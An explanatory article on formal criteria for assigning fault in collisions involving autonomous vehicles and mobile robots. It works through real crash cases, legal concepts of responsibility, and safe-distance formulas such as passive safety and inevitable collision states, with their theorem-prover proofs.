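# Formal criteria for assigning fault in collisions involving autonomous robots and vehicles

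## What has to be decided after a collision with an autonomous machine?

A fault criterion is a rule for deciding from the facts of a collision who, if anyone, was at fault. Police officers, insurers and courts have long applied such rules to human drivers. Those rules often use words like "careful" and "reasonable", and people apply them mostly by judgement. Engineers have written criteria that a computer can evaluate for mobile robots and for cars with an automated driving system (the hardware and software that do all the driving while switched on). These criteria are based on different ideas of how a machine should behave around people, and they can assign fault differently for the same crash.

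On 27 August 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi was stopped at the corner of West 8th Avenue and Delaware Street in Denver when a driver hit a stopped car behind it and pushed that car into the robotaxi. According to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026), both human drivers blamed the Waymo, saying it had stopped suddenly for no apparent reason. Waymo said its car had stopped to yield to a pedestrian, an account also reported in Axios' *Poll* (2026). One of the drivers saw nobody cross. The corner has no marked crosswalk or stop sign, but Colorado law requires drivers to yield to pedestrians even at unmarked crossings. Police cited the driver who started the chain of collisions for following too closely, and found no indication that the Waymo had caused the crash.

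The quickest rule would be to look at who ran into whom. In Denver it gives the same answer as the police, and a benchmark for driving software, *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), uses a version in which a stationary car is not at fault when another car touches it. But counterexamples are easy to find. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, describes two: two cars creep up a hill until the front one rolls back into the one behind, and a stationary car suddenly reverses, fast, into a parking space. In both cases the rear car has hit someone from behind, but common sense may well blame the car in front.

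Fault is harder to assign when a car brakes for no good reason. Fortune's *Amazon self-driving robotaxi unit Zoox under U.S. investigation* (2024) reported that two Zoox vehicles had braked suddenly and that motorcyclists had run into the back of them. These crashes look like the one in Denver, with the machine in front and a human behind. But *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), concludes that the vehicles contributed to four collisions, three of which injured someone. Zoox recalled the software on 258 vehicles. According to NHTSA's recall notice (2025), the vehicle might brake hard in several situations, including when a motorcyclist came up fast from behind.

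*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, gives some idea of how often the simple rule of blaming the striking vehicle misleads. The researchers read the crash reports that US operators of highly automated vehicles had filed for July 2021 to December 2024, and kept 159 crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. Of these, 53 were front-to-rear crashes. The automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in three of the 53, but the researchers judged it the primary contributor, or possibly so, in seven. The simple rule would therefore clear the automated vehicle in at least four crashes where the researchers suspected it. Across all 159 crashes the two counts are nearly equal, at 22 and 23, which hides the mismatch within crash types. These figures are uncertain because they include cases judged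 only possible, and because they rest on narratives that the companies wrote and often redacted.

### Four senses of "responsible"

The Denver police saw no sign that the Waymo had caused the crash, presumably meaning that it had done nothing wrong. In another sense it probably did cause the crash, because if it had driven on, the car behind it would presumably not have been standing in the way. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such meanings using a scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, and applies it to an invented collision at sea.

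A crewless cargo ship sails under remote control. The operator ashore sees that it is on course to hit a crewed vessel, but the link drops before the operator can steer it away, and the ship switches to autonomous operation. It is raining heavily, and salt has built up on the poorly maintained camera lenses. The software fails to classify the obstacle in time, and the ship holds its course. The crew of the other vessel expect the ship to follow the international collision regulations. By the time they realise that it will not, they cannot get out of the way, and several of them die.

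Causal responsibility is the broadest sense of responsibility. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. The lost link, the salted lenses and the manufacturer's decision that the system was fit for use all meet this test, which does not rank them. Role-responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position, such as the owner's duty to maintain the cameras. Legal liability means that an actor can be punished or ordered to pay compensation. Moral responsibility depends on whether an actor could have chosen otherwise and could have foreseen the result. To deserve blame, the actor must also have fallen short of the care owed to others.

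Being a cause of a collision is necessary for liability and for blame, but not sufficient for either. A remote operator's failure to send a ship a steering command was one of the causes of the collision, and steering clear was the operator's job. But the operator could not have sent the command because the link was down, so Porter and colleagues do not morally blame the operator for that failure. They do allow for another charge, that the operator could have raised an alarm with the other ship and did not.

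On this account, the machine cannot be legally or morally responsible. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot choose to act differently, so it can have tasks but no duties. If that is right, "the robot was at fault" can only mean that the robot's conduct helped cause the collision and fell short of a standard that people had set for it, and formal criteria are best read that way. Which person or company is responsible for the shortfall is a separate question, and the answer can seem one-sided. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, only the safety driver was held criminally liable, although federal investigators had documented engineering failures.

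### The legal vocabulary

Negligence is legal liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. In common-law countries, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of a kind the duty covers. *Automatorts* (Talley, 2019) adopts an economic reading, under which reasonable care includes every precaution whose expected benefit exceeds its cost. How to apply any of this to software is disputed.

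Under strict liability, whoever caused the harm pays for it, however careful they were. A Denver transport official told Westword that Waymo would be liable if its car caused a crash, which, read literally, is strict liability. For human drivers, US states overwhelmingly use negligence instead.

A product defect is a failing in a product's design, manufacture or warnings that makes its producer liable. Whether the injured person must prove that the producer was careless depends on the place and the type of claim. A recall such as Zoox's is a regulatory step and does not by itself establish that anyone owes damages.

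Comparative fault divides the damages among the parties according to their shares of fault. If a court puts 40 percent of the fault on the injured person and 60 percent on the defendant, the injured person recovers 60 percent of the loss. In most US states, an injured person whose share of the fault exceeds about half recovers nothing. Talley names Alabama, Maryland and Virginia among the few states that still bar any claimant who was negligent at all.

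### Why "never collide" cannot be the standard

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that absolute safety, meaning an action after which no accident can follow, is impossible. Their example is a car in the middle lane of a motorway, with other cars ahead of it, behind it and on both sides. Any of these cars could swerve or drive into it, and nothing it does can rule that out. A rule can't keep cars out of this position either, because it arises on every highway with more than two lanes, and a car that had to avoid it would have to stay parked. Westword mentions a similar real case, a fatal crash in which a human driver struck an empty Waymo from behind in standstill traffic.

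More caution does not solve the problem either. A car that assumed the worst of everyone would have to leave enough room for the vehicle ahead to stop instantly, and traffic could not flow with gaps that large. Too much caution can also cause crashes. Zoox acknowledged in its recall report that its software "may have reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard".

A workable criterion therefore has to state what the machine must guarantee to others and what it may assume about them. It might have to be at rest by the time of any contact, a guarantee that roboticists call passive safety. It might be allowed to assume that the car ahead will not brake harder than a stated rate, as Mobileye's model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), does. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such numbers. They matter because if the leader brakes harder than the assumed limit, the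 follower can hit it without having broken the rule.

### The parts of a fault criterion

Every fault criterion needs recorded facts, a standard of conduct, some assumptions about the other parties, and a form of verdict. The Denver argument was partly about a fact, whether there was a pedestrian, and partly about the standard. Whether there was a pedestrian could decide the case if the leading car must have a reason to stop, but it hardly matters if a following driver must leave room for any stop.

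A replay test from *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) shows the same parts in mathematical form. It starts from a simulated collision $\xi$ between a target vehicle and an adversary. The test holds the adversary's trajectory fixed, hands the target to a different driving policy $\pi$, and runs the scene again to get the outcome $\mathcal{C}_\pi(\xi)$. The collision was preventable if at least one policy in a permitted set $\Pi$ avoids it:

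$$\mathrm{Prev}(\xi)=\mathbf{1}\left[\exists\,\pi\in\Pi:\ \mathrm{Collision}(\mathcal{C}_\pi(\xi))=0\right]$$

The bracket gives 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The facts are the two vehicles' movements, and the verdict is yes or no. The choice of $\Pi$ sets the standard of conduct, which can be strict or lenient. The widest set allows every manoeuvre within the vehicle's physical limits. A narrower one allows only changes of speed along the path that the target actually took, and the narrowest contains a single driver model. If braking alone would have avoided the collision, then so would some policy in the widest set. But a collision that only a swerve could have avoided is preventable under the widest set and unpreventable under the set that allows only speed changes, even though the facts are the same.

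Holding the adversary's trajectory fixed involves a less obvious assumption, that the adversary would have done exactly the same whatever the target did. This is reasonable for a driver who never looked up, but doubtful for one who was watching and reacting.

A criterion can assign each party a share of the fault, as comparative fault does, instead of only deciding whether each party was at fault. A yes-or-no verdict is of limited help to a court that has to divide damages.

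### Before the crash and after it

Engineers can use a criterion as a design rule that the machine must obey while it drives, and investigators can use the same criterion after a crash to judge blame. A design rule has to hold for everything the assumptions allow other people to do, and the machine has to apply it with the sensor data it has at the time. An investigator checks a single sequence of events, often knowing more than the machine could have known. For example, the replay test needs the other vehicle's whole trajectory, which nobody has until the crash is over.

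Whether a machine broke its design rule does not settle whether it is to blame for a collision. A car can follow too closely every day for a year, but liability does not arise until it hits someone, because liability requires actual harm. A car can also keep to its rule throughout and still crash because somebody else did something the rule allowed it to assume would not happen. And an investigator who judges the machine using information that became available only later will condemn conduct that was sound at the time.

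### Stopping distance

Whether a machine could have stopped is largely a matter of school physics. Stopping distance is the distance covered during the response time (the delay between a danger becoming detectable and the brakes acting) plus the distance covered while braking to rest. With speed $v$, response time $\rho$ and constant braking $b$,

$$d = v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

During the response time, the vehicle continues at speed $v$ and covers $v\rho$. It then takes $v/b$ seconds to brake to rest at an average speed of $v/2$, which gives the second term, $v^2/(2b)$. The RSS safe following distance combines the same two terms, with allowances for the rear car speeding up before it reacts and for the distance the front car travels while braking.

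A car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, with a response time of one second and braking of 6 metres per second squared. It covers 13.9 metres before the brakes act and 16.1 metres while braking, so it needs 30 metres to stop. At 100 km/h it needs about 92 metres, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. If a stationary car comes into view only 20 metres ahead, the car travelling at 50 km/h will still be doing about 39 km/h on impact. Halving the response time cuts the stopping distance to 23 metres, which is still too long. After a real crash, both the response time $\rho$ and the braking rate $b$ are open to argument, since $\rho$ depends on when the danger became detectable and $b$ depends on the tyres, the brakes and the road.

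## Could the machine have stopped in time?

A car travelling at 50 km/h cannot stop for a stationary car that comes into view 20 metres ahead. If it also has no room to swerve, a collision is already unavoidable. Any fault must lie in its earlier choice of speed, or of where to drive at that speed. Roboticists have studied such situations since the early 2000s, mainly to build robots that avoid them. Their definitions can also serve as fault criteria after a collision, and one group has proved theorems about robots that are never "to blame" in a precise sense.

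### States with no way out

*Inevitable Collision States* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) introduced the basic concept of an inevitable collision state, in which a robot will eventually hit something whatever trajectory it follows. The state includes the robot's speed as well as its position, so a robot that is safe at one speed may be certain to crash from the same position at another.

The simplest case is a robot heading straight for a wall. With speed $v$ and maximum braking $b$, it needs $v^2/(2b)$ metres to stop. If it is closer than that, it can no longer avoid the wall. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) plots these states as the region between the wall and a parabola. A robot that can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 1 metre to stop from 2 metres per second, and 4 metres to stop from 4 metres per second.

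An obstacle that moves needs more room. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, worked out the case of an object coming straight at the robot at a constant speed $V$. Stopping does not help, because the object will then run into the stationary robot. The robot has to brake, go into reverse and back away at speed $V$. If it can accelerate backwards as hard as it can brake, the gap it needs is

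$$\frac{(v+V)^2}{2b}$$

Fraichard concluded that a robot can stay safe only if it accounts for its own braking limits, how the objects around it will move, and the whole future, since a collision may lie beyond any fixed planning horizon. Robots already working among the public did not meet these conditions. The museum guides Minerva, Rhino and Robox chose only speeds from which they could stop before the nearest object, but they treated moving people as stationary. MAid, an automated wheelchair tested in the concourse of Ulm's main station, allowed for people's movement but ignored any collision beyond a set time.

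Yet these robots had spent long periods in crowds without noticeable collision problems. Fraichard conjectured that the people had done all the avoiding, and that there could have been collisions in a crowd of blind people. If so, a record without collisions is weak evidence that a machine could have stopped for someone in its path.

Judgments made after a crash about whether the machine could have avoided it are prone to hindsight bias. An investigator who knows how everyone moved can usually find a last moment when the machine could still have escaped. For example, even a parked robot hit by a lorry could have driven away before the lorry arrived.

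The machine has to decide without knowing what other people will do. It could allow for everything they might do, but the area they might reach grows with every second. Fraichard explains in an article for *ERCIM News* that this area soon covers every position, leaving no safe path. *Motion Safety with People* therefore rules out absolute safety for robots among people, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did for cars.

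One way to deal with uncertainty about how an obstacle will move is to treat it as an opponent. *Adversarially Robust Geometric Safety Certificates for Nonholonomic Robots Against Maneuvering Obstacles* (2026) defines an inevitable collision state as one in which, for every control the robot might apply, some permitted movement of the obstacle leads to a collision. Despite the name, a collision is not certain in such a state, because a person who does not want to be hit may never make that movement. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a robot never enters such a state if it has sufficiently greater control over its motion than the obstacle has. A delivery robot on a pavement would struggle to achieve that advantage over a cyclist.

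The set of inevitable collision states is also hard to compute. According to *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, most methods for approximating it are either too conservative or give no proper guarantee. Practical methods try a limited number of manoeuvres, because there are infinitely many. *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* points out that such a method may wrongly conclude that a state has no escape, but any escape it finds is real. This error is on the safe side for a robot planning its route, but an investigator who used the same method after a crash could excuse a machine that still had a way out.

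### At rest when the collision happens

Fraichard responded to these difficulties with the motto "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing". Maček, Vasquez and colleagues had already defined two such weaker guarantees for a self-driving car in *Towards Safe Vehicle Navigation in Dynamic Urban Scenarios* (2009).

The first guarantee is passive safety, which means that the machine will be at rest by the time of any contact. A state is passively safe if at least one braking manoeuvre from it avoids a collision until the machine has stopped. Maček and colleagues' planner tried several braking manoeuvres at each step and accepted a state if one of them worked. They had equipped a real car, but their reported results came from simulation.

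A fault criterion that requires the machine to stop before contact is very easy to apply, because it depends mainly on the machine's speed at the moment of contact. If the machine was still moving, it was at fault, unless the other party did something outside the criterion's assumptions. If everyone adopts the criterion and always stops before contact, there are no collisions, because a collision requires at least one moving party.

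But other people do not always stop, and some cannot. Maček and colleagues give the example of a robot that drives onto a railway track. The robot is passively safe because it would have time to stop before a train hit it, but the train may be unable to stop even if the driver brakes at once.

They therefore defined passive friendly safety, which still requires the machine to be at rest by the time of any collision, but also requires that whoever runs into it has had time to slow down and stop. The braking manoeuvre must stay free of collisions until the machine has stopped, and then for as long as the slowest-braking object nearby needs to stop. This requires some knowledge of how well other people and vehicles can brake, and assumes that they want to avoid a collision.

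It helps to compare these guarantees with full avoidance. If the machine reacts instantly, the gap that Fraichard's formula requires can be split into three parts:

$$\frac{(v+V)^2}{2b}=\frac{v^2}{2b}+\frac{Vv}{b}+\frac{V^2}{2b}$$

The machine covers $v^2/(2b)$ while it brakes to rest, and the object covers $Vv/b$ in the same time. The last part, $V^2/(2b)$, is the room the machine needs to back away from an object that keeps coming. Passive safety leaves this part out. Passive friendly safety adds a similar distance for the object to brake in, so the machine no longer has to back away.

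### The safe distances, term by term

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, expressed these ideas as distances and proved that a robot that keeps these distances is safe. Intuitively, safe means that "no collision can ever happen where the robot is to blame". The robot is to blame for any collision with a stationary obstacle, but if the obstacle can move, blame depends on the level of safety.

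The robot makes a new decision at least once every $\varepsilon$ seconds. It is always allowed to brake fully, and if it has stopped, it may stay where it is. It may choose a new curve and accelerate at a rate $A$ only if the gap to every obstacle is larger than a safe distance. That distance has to cover the worst case, in which the robot accelerates for the whole control delay $\varepsilon$ and only then starts to brake.

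During the delay the robot travels up to $s=v\varepsilon+\tfrac{1}{2}A\varepsilon^2$ metres. With stationary obstacles only, which Mitsch and colleagues call static safety, the gap must exceed

$$d_{\text{static}}=\frac{v^2}{2b}+s\left(1+\frac{A}{b}\right)$$

The first term is the braking distance from the present speed, and the 1 in the bracket adds the distance $s$ itself. By the end of the delay the robot has sped up to $v+A\varepsilon$, so it needs more distance to brake. The extra braking distance is exactly $A/b$ times $s$, which is why $A/b$ appears in the bracket. If the robot holds its speed, $A$ is zero and the formula becomes the ordinary stopping distance, with $\varepsilon$ as the response time.

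For passive safety the obstacle may approach at any speed up to $V$. The robot needs $\varepsilon$ seconds to react and then $(v+A\varepsilon)/b$ seconds to brake to rest. In the worst case the obstacle comes straight at it for all of that time. Adding the distance the obstacle covers gives

$$d_{\text{passive}}=d_{\text{static}}+V\left(\varepsilon+\frac{v+A\varepsilon}{b}\right)$$

Passive friendly safety adds the obstacle's own stopping distance. If the obstacle takes up to $\tau$ seconds to react and can brake at $b_o$ or harder, then

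$$d_{\text{friendly}}=d_{\text{passive}}+\frac{V^2}{2b_o}+\tau V$$

Suppose that a delivery robot is moving along a corridor at 2 metres per second. It can brake at 2 and accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, and its control delay is a tenth of a second. People in the corridor walk at up to 1.5 metres per second, take up to a second to react and can then slow down at 3 metres per second squared. The robot needs these gaps before it may accelerate:

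| Part of the distance (metres) | Static | Passive | Passive friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's braking from its present speed | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Robot's control delay, including the extra braking | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Person's approach while the robot stops | – | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Person's reaction time | – | – | 1.5 |
| Person's braking | – | – | 0.4 |
| **Total** | **1.3** | **3.0** | **4.9** |

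More than half of the passive distance comes from the person's walking, but the distance also depends on what the robot does next. Mitsch and colleagues proved another version for a robot that can choose any acceleration within its limits. Under that version, a robot that holds its speed needs 2.85 metres instead of 3.03. If the gap is smaller than 2.85 metres, the robot has to slow down.

In another case, the robot accelerates when someone is 4 metres away, walking towards it and looking at a phone. It brakes a tenth of a second later and comes to rest after 1.15 seconds. The robot has travelled 1.3 metres and the person 1.7, so they are about a metre apart. The person looks up only as the robot stops, needs a second to react, and walks into it during that second. Under passive safety the robot is not to blame, because it was at rest and had kept the passive distance, but under passive friendly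 safety it is to blame, because it needed 4.9 metres and had only 4.

Under passive friendly safety, the person would be to blame if the robot had kept 4.9 metres away and the person had still walked into it. Mitsch and colleagues state explicitly that an obstacle is to blame if the robot has left it enough room to stop and it decides not to.

### What the theorem prover established

Simulations and road tests cover only the cases someone tried. Mitsch and colleagues wanted a result for every case, so they described the robot and the obstacle in a logic for systems that combine software decisions with continuous movement, and checked the proofs with the theorem prover KeYmaera. The formulas use symbols instead of numbers for the braking rate, control delay and obstacle speed limit, so the results hold for any values of these.

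The proof of passive safety uses induction over the robot's control decisions to show that, whenever the robot is moving, the gap is larger than $v^2/(2b)+Vv/b$. The robot starts at rest, so the condition holds initially. If it holds before a decision, it also holds afterward. Braking preserves it because the distance the robot needs shrinks at least as fast as the gap does, and the robot may accelerate only if the gap is larger by the amount that the control delay can use up. The robot therefore cannot touch anything while it is moving.

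The theorem for passive friendly safety states that the robot is safe whatever it chooses to do within the rules, and that the obstacle has at least one way of stopping in time. The claim about the obstacle needs a different kind of proof because it only requires that one suitable movement exists.

Although 85 percent of the proof steps were automatic, people still had to supply the key conditions and simplify some of the arithmetic. The prover checked the proof, so the reasoning is unlikely to contain mistakes, and disputes are much more likely to be about the assumptions.

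In the basic models, the robot is a single point that drives forwards along smooth curves. It knows its own position and speed exactly, it can decelerate at $b$ or more, and its controller always reacts within $\varepsilon$. No obstacle moves faster than $V$. The passive friendly theorem also requires that the robot does not start too close to anyone. Mitsch and colleagues say that a proof can't show whether its model is realistic.

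They then relaxed several of these assumptions for passive safety. If the robot may be wrong about its position by some amount, it has to add that amount to the gap. Weak brakes require a larger increase. If a wet floor could halve the corridor robot's braking, the passive distance rises from 3.0 to 5.7 metres. So a robot that kept 3 metres on a wet floor was at fault if it should have allowed for the water, and not at fault if it was entitled to assume a dry floor. The proof covers both cases but doesn't determine which assumption the robot should have made.

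Mitsch and colleagues propose a monitor that runs alongside the controller to check whether the assumptions hold on a real robot. At each step, it compares the latest measurements and commands with what the proved model allows. If an obstacle is moving faster than $V$, or the controller accelerates when the gap is too small, the monitor triggers a fallback such as stopping. An investigator could use the same comparison to see whether the robot or the obstacle first departed from the model. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies this combination of proof and monitoring to a controller in Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, using the same logic and a successor of the same prover.

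A robot that never moves would satisfy all of these safety theorems, so Mitsch and colleagues separately proved that their robot can make progress. For example, it can reach a point on a straight lane, and it can cross an intersection if the other vehicle keeps moving and does not block the way forever.

### Stopping in the wrong place

Passive safety requires only that the machine can stop before contact and sets no limit on where it stops. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway satisfies this criterion if it is stationary by the time the next car arrives. Mitsch and colleagues describe such a robot as free to "go kamikaze", creating collisions that the other party can no longer prevent.

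The test also gives too much weight to whether the machine had fully stopped at the moment of impact. Suppose a robotaxi brakes hard for no reason and a motorcyclist hits it from behind, much as in the Zoox crashes that US regulators investigated. The robotaxi passes if it had just come to rest but fails if it was still rolling at 5 km/h, even though stopping more gently gave the motorcyclist slightly more room. A car cruising normally also fails if a speeding driver hits it from behind, unless the driver exceeded the assumed top speed. Mitsch and colleagues' passive orientation safety, which limits the machine's duties to what it can see, removes some of these verdicts.

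Passive friendly safety covers sudden stops by requiring a vehicle to leave others enough room to brake. If drivers on a motorway travel at up to 130 km/h, react within a second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared, they need up to about 145 metres to stop. A car that stops suddenly in the fast lane with someone 50 metres behind it has left too little room, so it is at fault under this criterion.

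The definition does not deal with a car that stops and stays where it is. If the nearest driver was 200 metres away when the car stopped, the car has met the friendly condition, and the definition does not require it to move again. If somebody comes along in the dark an hour later and fails to see it, most people would want to know why it was still there.

Pek and Althoff, in *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, draw on traffic rules to limit which standstills count as safe. The car must be in a permitted part of the lane, behind another vehicle that has stopped. A car at the back of a traffic jam is therefore safe, but one stopped alone in an empty fast lane is not safe by default. Working backwards from these standstills, they count a moving car as safe if it can reach another safe state without a collision and can keep doing so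 for ever. In their view, a driver who crashes into the back of the jam or cuts in has broken the traffic rules, and the automated car is not accountable for the collision.

Pek and Althoff's method depends on more assumptions, including that nobody reverses in a lane and that a driver being overtaken does not accelerate. If someone breaks one of these assumptions, the method can allow for it by enlarging the area that person might occupy, which leaves the automated car fewer safe states.

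For some machines, stopping is itself a hazard. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) contrasts walking humanoids with ordinary factory machines, which reach a safe state when a protective stop cuts the power. A walking humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto someone. It has to keep balancing to stand still, and there is no certified way to make it stop like this yet. For such a robot, a fault criterion would have to define "at rest" as a controlled standstill and include a rule for falls.

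Robot arms have a smaller version of the same problem, because an arm can hit itself while slowing down. *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control* (2025) therefore applies the passive safety test with the robot's own body as an obstacle. It accepts a combination of joint positions and speeds only if the arm could brake every joint as hard as possible and stop without touching itself.

### Who decides how fast people can move?

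All of the moving-obstacle distances depend on $V$, which cannot be derived mathematically. For the corridor robot, $V$ was set at 1.5 metres per second, on the assumption that nobody moves faster. Suppose that someone is running towards the robot at 3 metres per second, and it accelerates when they are 3.5 metres away, which is more than the 3.0 metres required under that assumption. The robot starts braking after a tenth of a second, but the runner reaches it before it can stop.

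With $V$ set at 1.5, the robot kept its distance and the runner broke the assumption, so the robot is not at fault. On the same facts with $V$ set at 3, the robot needed 4.8 metres but had only 3.5, so it is at fault. The operator could have found out whether people run in that corridor, so the dispute would be over whether 1.5 was a reasonable choice. A lower figure lets the robot move faster and also makes it look less at fault, which is a good reason not to leave the choice to its manufacturer alone.

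Assuming a very high speed for obstacles isn't the answer either, because the robot must then drive more slowly. Mitsch and colleagues calculated how fast a robot could pass through a doorway with 25 centimetres to spare. A robot that could brake and accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, with a control delay of a twentieth of a second, could go through at 0.61 metres per second if nothing else moved. If people might move at 1 metre per second, it had to slow to 0.12 metres per second. In one of the other configurations they tried, with obstacles moving at 2 metres per second and a longer delay, the robot could not drive through at all.

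Althoff and colleagues argue that in crowds the set of inevitable collision states is often so large that a robot has to stop and wait far too much. They instead calculate the probability of a crash if the robot makes the best manoeuvre available. They also let simulated people react to the robot, with anything from no effort to as much as they can manage. Assuming that people ignore the robot overstates the risk, as long as nobody is trying to be hit. Including their reactions is probably closer to how crowds behave, but using a probability leaves a court or an insurer to decide how much risk was acceptable. If a robot accepted a 2 percent chance of a collision and the collision happened, they would have to decide whether 2 percent was too much.

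Recent guarantees are often stronger than passive safety because they rule out all collisions, but they too depend on stated limits. *HumanHalo* (2025) plans a small drone's flight among people by computing every position that any part of a body could reach. Its guarantee holds if people stay within assumed limits on speed and acceleration, and if the planner finds a permitted path every time it looks for one. The second condition is assumed because finding a safe set that guaranteed it would take far too much computation. *SC3BF* (2026) proves that a vehicle with limited control inputs can avoid collisions if it starts in a safe state and obstacles stay within a maximum speed, which the designer must choose but can set to any value.

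*Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026), a critical review of the type of safety filter that *SC3BF* uses, makes the general point that safety around moving obstacles depends on explicit assumptions about the surroundings, such as a limit on obstacle speed, and on whether the robot has enough control to cope with them. *Adversarially Robust Geometric Safety Certificates for Nonholonomic Robots Against Maneuvering Obstacles* estimates such limits from recent observations of the obstacle instead of fixing them in advance, and shows that the estimates are high enough with high probability. This would help less with a person who suddenly starts running than with one who is already running.

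On roads, assuming that obstacles can move in any direction at up to a single maximum speed requires too much space between vehicles. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and can brake at 6 m/s² and accelerate at 1 m/s², with a control delay of 0.1 seconds. If other vehicles may travel at up to 50 km/h in any direction, the passive distance is about 51 metres, and it applies to the car behind and the car in the next lane as well as to oncoming traffic. No city street has room for that. Cars can drive closer together only because their drivers assume that others will stay in lane and not suddenly turn round.

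## Did it move faster than its sensors could see?

A robot can keep a safe distance only from obstacles it can detect. Suppose the corridor robot is travelling at 2 metres per second when someone steps out of a doorway half a metre in front of it. Its log shows an empty corridor, then a person, then full braking a tenth of a second later. An investigator who considers only what the robot detected will find nothing wrong. By the same reasoning, a robot that drove into a wall because its lens was dirty would not be at fault, and worse sensors would excuse more collisions. So the robot also needs some duty towards the space it cannot detect.

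### Treating hidden space as occupied

In *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments*, Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012) assume that any point the robot's sensors do not show to be empty may hold an object that is about to move in any direction, at any speed up to some maximum. The area that such an object might reach is a disc that grows with time, so the part of the floor that is certainly empty shrinks from its edges and eventually vanishes. The robot must be able to stop before the edge reaches it.

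If it cannot, it is in a braking inevitable collision state, meaning that every way of braking leads to a possible collision before the robot is at rest. In symbols, a state $s$ is of this kind if

$$\forall u\in U_b(s)\;\;\exists t\in[0,t_u):\quad A(s,u,t)\cap B(t)\neq\varnothing$$

Here $U_b(s)$ is the set of braking manoeuvres available from $s$, and $t_u$ is the time manoeuvre $u$ takes to stop the robot. $A(s,u,t)$ is the floor area the robot covers at time $t$, and $B(t)$ is the floor area that objects might cover by then.

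A braking inevitable collision state is much easier to check for than an ordinary one, because the robot has to look ahead only until it stops. Bouraine and colleagues prove that, within the hidden space, the robot needs to consider only the boundary of the visible area, since anyone coming from further back has to cross it first. A stationary robot is never in a braking inevitable collision state, so a robot that starts at rest can stay out of such states forever if it always has a workable braking manoeuvre available.

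They tested this in a simulation with 22 moving objects that did not react to the robot. The robot could see 80 metres and brake at 7 metres per second squared, and the robot and the objects could all move at up to 15 metres per second. At top speed the robot needed about 48 metres of clear view: 16 to brake, and 32 for the distance an oncoming object could travel in that time. Collisions still happened over several runs, but the robot was at rest each time.

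Under this criterion, the robot in the corridor is at fault because it should have treated the doorway as if someone were about to come out. Using the passive distance from the corridor example, it could travel at no more than 1.5 metres per second when 2 metres from the doorway, and 0.8 metres per second when 1 metre away.

The same duty is more restrictive on a street. Suppose a car passes a row of parked vans with 1.5 metres to spare. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second crosses that gap in one second, so a driver who needs a second to react cannot meet the criterion at any speed. An automated car with a response time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared would have to stay below about 17 km/h. Few people would accept that limit on every street with parked vans, though it may be sensible outside a school. RSS avoids the problem by limiting the hazards a car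 must allow for in hidden areas.

Bouraine and colleagues also assume the robot can see all around itself. Without a view to the rear, it could never start moving, because somebody might be right behind it and walking faster.

### Answering only for what is in view

Passive orientation safety, which Mitsch and colleagues introduced, removes the duty towards people behind the robot. The robot answers for collisions with obstacles in its field of vision, and it must be able to stop before it leaves the area it has observed. If an obstacle starts outside that area and hits the robot, the obstacle is at fault. The condition is

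$$v\neq 0\;\rightarrow\;\Big(\lVert p_r-p_o\rVert>0\;\lor\;\big(\mathit{Visible}\le 0\,\land\,|\beta|<\gamma\big)\Big)$$

While the robot is moving ($v\neq 0$), either there must be some distance between its position $p_r$ and the obstacle's position $p_o$, or the obstacle must have been out of view when the robot last chose its path and the robot must have stayed inside the area it could see then. *Visible* is positive if the obstacle was in view when the robot chose that path. The angle $\gamma$ is the width of the field of vision, centered on the robot's heading, and $\beta$ is the angle through which the robot has turned since it chose the path.

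To satisfy this, the robot keeps the passive distance from every visible obstacle. It must also choose a curve on which it has a clear distance ahead:

$$\gamma\,|r|>d_{\text{static}}$$

The right-hand side is the static distance from before, the distance the robot itself needs to stop. The left-hand side is the length of the robot's path, a curve of radius $r$, that lies inside its field of vision. On a circle, the angle between the robot's heading and the straight line to a point ahead on the path is half the angle the robot will turn before reaching that point. The field of vision extends $\gamma/2$ to each side, so it covers the path up to the point where the robot will have turned through $\gamma$. The length of that arc is $\gamma|r|$, with $\gamma$ in radians.

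The corridor robot needs 1.31 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. If its field of vision is 60 degrees wide, or 1.05 radians, it can see 1.05 metres of a curve with a radius of 1 metre. That is less than its stopping distance, so it must slow down or turn less sharply. On a curve with a radius of 2 metres, it can see 2.09 metres, which is enough. Mitsch and colleagues proved with KeYmaera that a robot that follows both rules satisfies passive orientation safety.

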